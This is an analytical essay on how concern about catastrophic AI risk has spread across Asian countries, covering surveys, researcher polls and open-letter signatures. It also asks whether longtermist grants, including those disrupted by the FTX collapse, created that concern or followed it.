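In the yearly Ipsos survey on AI, 58% of Singaporeans reported feeling anxious in both 2025 and 2026. ISCA, the city's institute of accountants, links this to jobs, privacy and the economy. Worldwide, nervousness and excitement are now almost equally common, and the same people often feel both, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

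None of these answers measures concern about extinction. A Filipino call-centre worker may be very worried about losing her job to a chatbot without ever having considered that AI might kill everyone. A Korean engineer who thinks extinction is possible may still be more excited than concerned about AI.

### Why India ranks both high and low

Two 2025 polls on general concern about AI ranked India very differently. In Pew's survey early that year, only 19% of Indian adults were mainly concerned about AI, one of the lowest shares in the survey. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that when it polled people that summer, 40% of Indians in Generation Z called the dangers of AI "very serious", tied with the United States for the highest share. The share was 13% in China and 12% in Japan.

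The difference between the questions could explain the whole gap. Suppose 100 young Indians answer both questions, and 40 call the dangers very serious. If 21 of those 40 are at least as excited as they are concerned, only 19 will tell Pew they are mainly concerned. Those answers would put India near the top of GlobeScan's ranking and near the bottom of Pew's.

The two surveys also covered different people. GlobeScan's figure is for one generation, while Pew's is for all adults, only 14% of whom had heard a lot about AI. People who know almost nothing about AI may well give no clear answer, which lowers the share who say they are concerned even if those who do answer are no less afraid.

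Opinion in India may also have changed during the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the Ipsos data, shows nervousness about AI rising by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country. Yet in Public First's 2026 poll, Indians were among the most hopeful about what AI would do for society. A funder could accurately quote one of these polls to show that Indians are alarmed and another to show that they are not.

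### Sampling, translation and familiarity

Pollsters often reach different parts of the population in different countries. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers telephoned people in Japan and South Korea but met them face to face in India and Indonesia. Bricker (2023) explains that Ipsos's Indian sample represents a large part of the urban population, from the higher and middle social classes. Ipsos could therefore record a sharp rise in nervousness among Indian city dwellers while opinion in the villages stayed the same.

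Hankook Research invited 35,245 people to its online survey, and 1,000 completed it. The company gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample. Hankook adjusted the results for age, sex and region, but the true error could still be larger if people who are curious about AI were more likely to take part.

Translation causes a different problem, because "concerned" can mean anything from mildly uneasy to badly frightened. A translator has to choose how strong a word to use, and fewer respondents will probably agree with a stronger one. "Threat" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to national security, crime or the survival of humanity. Asking directly about extinction removes some of this ambiguity.

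People also use answer scales differently. Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with almost every statement in the Ipsos data, whether hopeful or worried, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* interprets the results as pessimism because few Japanese respondents expect AI to improve their lives. But some respondents may avoid strong answers. If so, many young Japanese may think the dangers are fairly serious, in addition to the 12% who call them "very serious."

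Familiarity with AI can either raise or lower fear. In the Korean survey, 62% of people interested in AI felt fear, compared with 53% of those who were not, and the interested group also felt much more anticipation. But adults under 30, who had the most experience with chatbots, were the least afraid, at 46%, compared with 66% of people in their fifties. More education about AI would therefore not necessarily make a country more worried. A course specifically about catastrophic risk might have a different effect from using a chatbot at work.

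### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known regional result from researchers is about timing. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project with roots in the rationalist community, and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 answered. Grace's team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave this an even chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America.

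The survey grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, so a Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California counted as Asian. Many readers nevertheless took the result as a difference between East and West. The forecasts also date from six years before ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

A person can expect very capable machines soon and look forward to them, so an early forecast doesn't necessarily show concern. Suppose one researcher is certain that such machines will exist in 20 years, but gives them only a 1% chance of causing extinction. Her estimate of the risk over those 20 years is 1%. A second researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the machines will exist by then, and a 20% chance that they will cause extinction if they do. His estimate is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, although he expects much slower progress.

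The third AI Impacts survey, from 2023, asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents put it at 5% or more. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear catastrophe. If other sceptics did the same, the result exaggerates how worried the profession is.

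Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how nearly 4,000 researchers answered an open-ended question about what worried them. Most were preoccupied with everyday misuse of AI rather than an apocalypse. This doesn't contradict the 5% figure, since someone can accept a small chance of extinction without naming it as their main worry.

Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is strong evidence of unease, though researchers could support a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks rather than extinction. The figure is for researchers as a whole, so it does not show whether those in China or India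 agree with those in the United States.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case a funded course in an Asian city could create concern. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying the same researchers before and after a course, and comparing them with similar researchers who never took one.

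### Asian signatures on two statements

At least five people working in Asia signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk: four scientists in mainland China and Audrey Tang in Taiwan. The full number is probably higher, because the published list gives job titles and institutions but not countries. Even 20 would be about 6% of the more than 350 people who had signed when the Statement came out. Counting by nationality would give a larger number, since many Asian-born scientists work at American universities and companies.

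The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the prominent early signatories. Because anyone could sign online, the total later passed 100,000 and is not comparable with the much shorter list of 2023.

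Signatures on the two texts also indicate different views. The first text calls for extinction to be treated as a global priority but proposes no policy. The second proposes a ban and lists several reasons for it, including lost jobs, lost freedoms and extinction. Someone who fears extinction but thinks a ban would be unworkable might sign only the first, while a trade unionist who cares mainly about jobs might sign only the second.

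The organisers' contacts can distort a count of signatories by country even more than the wording does. If the organisers email 2,000 researchers in the United States and 50 in South Korea, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second sign, the letter will have 200 names from the United States and 10 from South Korea. South Korean researchers would look almost indifferent, even though they were twice as willing to sign.

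Both statements came from people who already had contacts in China, since Krueger had lectured for Concordia AI and Tegmark had spoken at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference. We don't know whether these contacts led to any particular signature, but they may have helped Chinese scientists hear about the statements early and trust the people behind them. Researchers in Hanoi or Dhaka are less likely to have had that advantage.

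Signing can also be riskier in some places than in others. A professor in Beijing might hesitate more than one in Toronto to sign an American campaign against a technology the Chinese government wants to develop.

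## Did funding come before concern or after it?

Polls and open letters can show that people worry about AI, but rarely why. Better evidence of the cause comes from comparing the dates of grants and warnings, and from looking at what happened when money suddenly disappeared, as it did after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### What each explanation predicts

A country's first grant should come before its first worried students and scientists if grants created concern, and after them if grants followed it. If grants created concern, more money should also lead to more worried people. But the same pattern would appear if grants followed concern, because funders would spend more where more people were already worried. A close match between funding and concern would therefore not show which caused the other, unless the funder had chosen the amounts for some unrelated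 reason.

What happens after a grant ends is more informative, if we count the people who become worried each year instead of the total. Suppose a funded group in an Asian city persuades 20 people a year that AI could cause a catastrophe, and another five reach that view by reading the news. After three years the city has 75 worried people. The grant then ends and the group closes. A year later the total has risen to 80, since nobody has changed their mind, but only five people became worried that year, down from 25. If funding had only followed concern, about 25 people a year would still become worried.

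Grants may also mainly pay for jobs, offices and events for people who were already concerned. In that case, concern comes before the funding, paid organisations appear soon after the funding arrives, and a cut ends people's salaries without changing what they believe.

### The earliest dates in five countries

The table gives the earliest known dates, so the real ones may be earlier. An official mention is a text that the government issued or signed about catastrophic harm from AI, or about keeping AI under human control.

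| Country | Recorded concern | Local group | Longtermist grant | Official mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | March 2023; papers on future machine intelligence by 2018 | Meetings from 2018; AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023 | February 2023, for a workshop | November 2023 |
| Singapore | By late 2023, in an interest group | The same interest group | 2025, for the Singapore AI Safety Hub | November 2023 |
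| India | By early 2023, among organisers | EA India by 2022; AI Safety India by 2025 | Probably 2023, through Impact Academy | November 2023 |
| China | 2015; much more explicit in 2021 | Concordia AI, early 2020s | None known for a mainland body | September 2021 |
| South Korea | Unclear | EA South Korea by 2023 | By 2023, for a translation | November 2023 |

The last column is of little use for comparing the countries. All five governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, and only China had an earlier text, its norms on human control. The summit can explain the other four dates without reference to local grants.

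China is the clearest case of concern coming before funding. No grant in the public lists is early enough to explain Huang Tiejun's 2015 article or his 2021 paper with Gao Wen.

In Japan, the first known grant came a month before the first clear record of concern. This order doesn't show that the concern itself began after the funding, because the grant paid for the conference whose organisers asked participants how they felt about AI. Without the grant, whatever the participants already believed would have gone unrecorded.

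In Singapore, the order depends on what counts as a grant. The interest group on AI safety existed more than a year before the Hub's first known grant. But effective altruists had held a conference there in 2022, and EA Singapore once had a full-time organiser. If the movement's donors paid for these, their money came before the interest group. The dates for India are too vague to order.

Funding levels don't match where the most prominent warnings came from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended almost $2 million for groups in Singapore, or about 33 cents per resident. The one AI safety grant in Japan with a published amount comes to less than a tenth of a cent per resident. Yet the most senior Asian scientists to warn of extinction work in mainland China, where no local organization is known to have received a grant. This comparison is crude because China has far more senior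 scientists than Singapore. It counts against the idea that funding makes famous professors concerned, but an effect on students could easily be too small to notice.

### South Korea: an institute without a movement

South Korea has a state AI safety institute but very little visible longtermist money or activity. In late 2023 its national effective altruism group communicated through a Discord server and was translating the movement's handbook into Korean with support from Open Philanthropy. Only the organisers came to the group's first social. Rationalists also have a small presence. *Seoul ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2025* (2025) invited readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten to a meetup whose organiser spoke English, though Korean speakers were welcome.

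*In-person AI safety communities*, a worldwide directory updated in March 2026, lists no Korean AI safety groups. It lists four in India and three in Vietnam, a much poorer country than South Korea. A Korean volunteer group may exist without having told the directory's editors, but there is no sign of a community like Tokyo's.

The South Korean government came to AI safety through diplomacy. In May 2024 it hosted the second international AI summit, where ten countries and the European Union affirmed the need to coordinate the science of AI safety. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists Japan, Singapore and South Korea among them, but not India or China. South Korea's AI safety institute opened that November, along with a consortium of 24 companies and institutions.

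Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* lists malfunctions, bias and deepfakes as risks, along with loss of control, such as autonomous replication and superintelligence. Kim, the institute's first director, said the government had already budgeted for measures against deepfakes in the following year. Deepfakes were therefore probably more urgent to officials than loss of control.

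SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, has gone further, describing experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might escape control and threaten "human existence". The passage does not identify the experts as Korean, and the institute may only have been summarising the international debate. Still, the idea reached Korean policy documents without a visible local movement or any known AI safety grant.

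Organisations with longtermist funding came later. FAR.AI held a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 for nearly 200 people, including speakers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the workshop took place alongside ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Many of the researchers would have been in Seoul for ICML anyway, so the choice of city shows little about FAR.AI's interest in South Korea.

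The science ministry also hosted a two-day conference that month, advertised in the AI Safety Institute's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security*, whose foreign partners included the Future of Life Institute. As in Singapore, the government had its own institution before the campaigners came to work with it.

### Whether grants were necessary or sufficient

People can come to worry about AI without local grants, as happened in several cases in China. The same probably happened in Japan, where people were meeting to discuss AI safety from 2018, though we know little about who paid their expenses.

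Japan and India suggest that grants were not enough to create wider concern. Three foreign funders paid for work in Japan around 2023, but three years later Koskinen still thought that politicians and the public had hardly heard of existential risk. Impact Academy had $3 million and chose India for one of its main projects, yet the chair of the summit's safety working group treated existential risk as an overused term.

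These examples show only that small grants were insufficient. The Tokyo workshop cost $72,827 and had 27 participants from Japan. If it convinced a third of them, it made nine people worried. No opinion poll could detect nine people in a country of more than 120 million, but they would make up almost a tenth of the roughly 100 people Koskinen counted in the field. The grant could therefore have been quite important to the local community without affecting public opinion.

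A cause can also matter without being necessary or sufficient. Smoking is a major cause of lung cancer, although some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers don't. Likewise, a paid organiser may make a student in Bangalore more likely to start worrying about AI, even if some students worry without one and many who attend every meeting remain unconvinced.

### Why the comparison can mislead

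Funders do not choose places at random, so concern that follows a grant may not have been caused by it. Suppose four of ten cities already have a professor who worries about AI. A funder gives each of those professors $50,000, and two years later their cities have lively discussion groups while the other six have none. The grants look very effective, but the professors might have started the groups anyway. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave AI Safety Argentina $77,000 for research scholarships in Buenos Aires, but local people had presumably organised that group because they already cared about the subject.

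A fairer comparison would be between funded groups and similar groups that asked for money and got none, of which Asia has a few. Aditya Raj's appeal for AI Safety India raised nothing, and Open Philanthropy had not funded AI Safety Tokyo by 2025. Yet the March 2026 directory describes the Indian group as active and the Tokyo group as very active. It also lists a student group at Raj's old institute in Agartala.

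This suggests that volunteers can keep a group running for a year or more. But the directory's editors don't explain how they judge activity, and people who gave up before starting a group would never be listed. The directory could easily miss people like Koskinen's dozen researchers, who found no funding in Japan and left the field. A funder could get much better evidence by using a lottery to choose among equally good applicants, then asking the people around both winners and losers about AI two years later.

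Local surveys miss some of the concern that grants create because people emigrate. The effective altruism group in Taiwan held regular reading groups around 2017, then faded as its leaders left to study or work abroad. If a course in Taipei convinces ten people and six move to California, a survey in Taiwan will find only four. An organiser from Brazil met people from poorer countries who had accepted the arguments about AI risk, gone abroad for fellowships and ended up helping companies make AI more capable. A grant that works as planned in its first year could therefore leave few worried people at home and might even speed up AI development.

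Finally, no country is a clean control, because a place without grants still gets Western books, films, news and summits. The National Taiwan University reading group runs workshops based on ARENA, the London training programme, so work done in London reaches students in Taipei even if nobody sends the group any money. The Bletchley summit brought AI safety to governments that may never have heard of longtermism.

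Language might help separate the effects of Western books from those of the technology itself. An organiser in Indonesia found that most writing on effective altruism was inaccessible to Indonesians because it was in English. If this writing contributes substantially to concern, Indonesians who read English well should worry more about extinction than those who don't but have similar jobs and education and use the same chatbots. If the two groups worry equally, the technology or local news is a better explanation.

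### When FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and the FTX Future Fund had been funding longtermist projects for most of that year. The collapse is a fairly good test of whether concern about AI lasted after funding was withdrawn, because the fraud that caused it was unrelated to how worried people in Manila or Jakarta were about AI.

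In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced that it was pausing most new longtermist commitments, probably for about a month, and would accept a smaller share of proposals afterwards. It expected former FTX grantees to apply, and the fall in Meta's share price had reduced the money available. But it promised to honour existing commitments and still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades.

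Small projects probably suffered more than large ones. In September 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund were together about $1 million a month short of what they wanted to spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $21 million in the first half of 2023, compared with about $18 million in all of 2022. Longtermist funding as a whole continued, so the test concerns a sharp cut for some groups.

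ChatGPT is an even bigger complication. OpenAI released it less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so money for many projects fell just as public interest in AI rose. If ChatGPT attracted as many newcomers as the missing grants would have, the total number of newcomers would barely change, and neither effect would be visible.

The Brazilian organiser, who had spoken to dozens of people running projects in poorer countries, wrote that many projects slowed down, froze or closed in the following months. Some organisers helped to support their families and could not wait for a new grant, so they had already moved on when money arrived months later. The scandal also hurt the movement's reputation. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers that AI safety was like a doomsday cult.

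Then, from about March 2023, people became much more willing to discuss even extreme scenarios, although money was still harder to get than before the collapse. This is one person's impression, and much of it comes from Brazil, but it fits the idea that news and new technology can spread concern while organisers still need salaries to act on it.

The best-documented Asian case is EA Philippines, which promotes effective altruism in general, not just AI safety. According to *EA Philippines' Progress in 2022*, the Infrastructure Fund gave it $89,350 in February 2022. The grant paid five people, equivalent to about 2.3 full-time staff, for a year. They also supported several student groups.

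The group later lost its funding. *EA Philippines needs your help* says that the funder might have studied the group's results more closely in better times, but did not expect to offer another grant even then. The FTX collapse was therefore only part of the reason. New directors took over and tried to raise money for salaries 40% lower per hour.

The group survived, and in October 2023 Manila hosted the movement's regional conference. Ackary and Bonoan report in *EA Philippines Progress Report Briefer* that the group found a wider range of donors, exceeded its budget target for the year to March 2025 and hired another member of staff. They add that members were leading projects in AI safety, among other causes. By 2026 there was also a separate AI safety group in Diliman, a district of Metro Manila.

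The money made a difference to EA Philippines. The first grant paid for student groups and for organisers' experience, both of which remained after it ended, and new donors helped the group recover. The case shows that a community can survive the loss of one funder, but not that it could have managed without any funders.

Indonesia's effective altruism group held its first event in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and had about 40 members a year later. Between a quarter and a third of them were strongly interested in AI safety. The group had a small support grant but no paid organiser, and its leader was a foreigner who expected to leave within a year. Interest in AI safety evidently grew there during the funding crisis, but the 2026 directory lists no Indonesian AI safety group. With so few members, even a paid organiser might not have changed that.

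In Japan, Blaine Rogers started his self-funded discussion group in the middle of the crisis. If money had been the main limit on people's interest, it would be surprising for activity in Tokyo to start growing then.

### The case that donors manufactured the concern

Some critics think the field as a whole owes its influence to money, regardless of what happened in one city. They begin with the small group that developed the field's central ideas. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary traces the term "existential risk" to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease and ageing. Nick Bostrom, who helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, coined the term in 2002 and made his longtermist case for reducing such risks a year later.

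Wealthy donors then built institutions around these ideas. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that four of the community's main activities reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. To illustrate, they imagine an American student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums that led to the job.

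Donors can pay for almost every step of such a career, as well as for the research that a journalist later quotes and the forecast that a minister's adviser looks up. Suppose the adviser consults a professor, a think tank and a survey, and gets a warning of extinction from each. If one foundation funded all three, partly because it already held the same view, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

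Journalists have described a similar pattern in Washington. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at Horizon, a programme that places technology experts in American policy jobs. It also gave tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks such as RAND. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research as a sign that fear of superintelligence affects where money goes. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund has since listed almost as much for 2025 alone.

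This argument works even if everyone is sincere. Donors only need to fund people who already share their priorities, and leave researchers who study workplace surveillance or biased software to find money elsewhere. After ten years, the funded group will have more professors, more papers and more former students in government, even if its arguments were no better.

Ahmed and colleagues make a narrower claim, that money from FTX in 2022 helped push ideas about existential risk into the mainstream within a year. The money plausibly helped, but ChatGPT appeared in the same period and is enough to explain much of the attention. They also observe that the community was "still going strong" after the Future Fund closed. This suggests that it did not depend on Bankman-Fried, though it still had other donors.

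### Why older warnings only partly answer it

People worried about machines long before anyone paid them to. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines improved, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, an idea Huang and Gao used in their 2021 paper. Crary's own dates support this, since Bostrom published his main argument 12 years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants.

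The donors had to be persuaded too. Tallinn began giving only after he read Yudkowsky's essays and became worried. At the start of the field, concern must have come before the money, because few people would spend a fortune on a danger they didn't believe in.

Wiener's essay shows that no donor invented the fear of powerful machines, but an old idea can remain obscure for decades until someone pays for conferences and salaries. To judge how many people would take that fear seriously today without the donors, we need to look at the reasons given by people who had little to gain from the grants, such as Yao in Beijing or Hinton in Toronto.

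Scholars' definitions of the field can also exaggerate donors' role. *AI extreme risk philanthropic sector*, an academic history, covers people and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI "through and with private philanthropy". That definition is sensible for a history of philanthropy, but using it to study whether philanthropy created concern would make concern appear to depend on donors, because it leaves out people like Huang. Ahmed and colleagues likewise chose to study places where effective altruists and their allies gather.

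The claim that funding created concern about AI safety is wrong about China's senior scientists, though it is more plausible as an explanation of the vocabulary they later borrowed from Western authors. The claim is also weak for Japan, where the guests at the 2023 workshop included scientists who had long been interested in advanced AI.

Singapore fits the critics' account better, because Tallinn had links to half of the committee that drafted the first Singapore Consensus. An official in another country who read the document might easily overestimate how many experts had reached the same view independently. But the committee also included scientists whose concern had other origins.

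India fits neither side's account well. Western donors paid to train people there, and the idea of extinction by AI was already old, but prominent experts at the Delhi summit did not campaign about it. South Korean officials adopted the language of superintelligence without any known local AI safety grant. The critics could answer that these officials learned it from international summits that donors had influenced. Ahmed and colleagues do find that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the AI safety community for solutions. Testing this for South Korea would require tracing who drafted the Korean documents and what they had read.

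### How grants turn concern into paid work

The claim that money mostly creates jobs and organisations fits many of the Asian cases. Japan's AI Alignment Network, the Singapore hub and the International Dialogues all gave people who already took advanced AI seriously a way to work together.

The organisations also seem to depend on money more than the beliefs do. Open Philanthropy's pause on commitments could end a salary within months without changing what an organiser in Manila believed. Longterm Wiki notes that some AI safety organisations had to restructure or cut back after FTX failed. In Tokyo, the volunteers kept their seminars going without grants, but their annual conference moved to Oxford.

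Funded jobs are harder to separate from concern about AI over several years, because a paid organiser has time to persuade people. Effective Altruism Hong Kong began in 2015, and 107 people joined its introductory programme between 2020 and late 2023. If a fifth of them came to worry about AI, that would be 21 people, about as many as now attend one of AI Safety Hong Kong's reading groups. Some might have reached the same view on their own after ChatGPT appeared.

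The Infrastructure Fund began to pay two of the Hong Kong organisers part-time in 2023, apparently including Kenneth Chan. Three years later, Chan gathered the team for AI Safety Hong Kong, which has raised no money of its own. The fund's support probably helped Chan stay in the movement long enough to start the group, but a search limited to AI safety grants would miss it.
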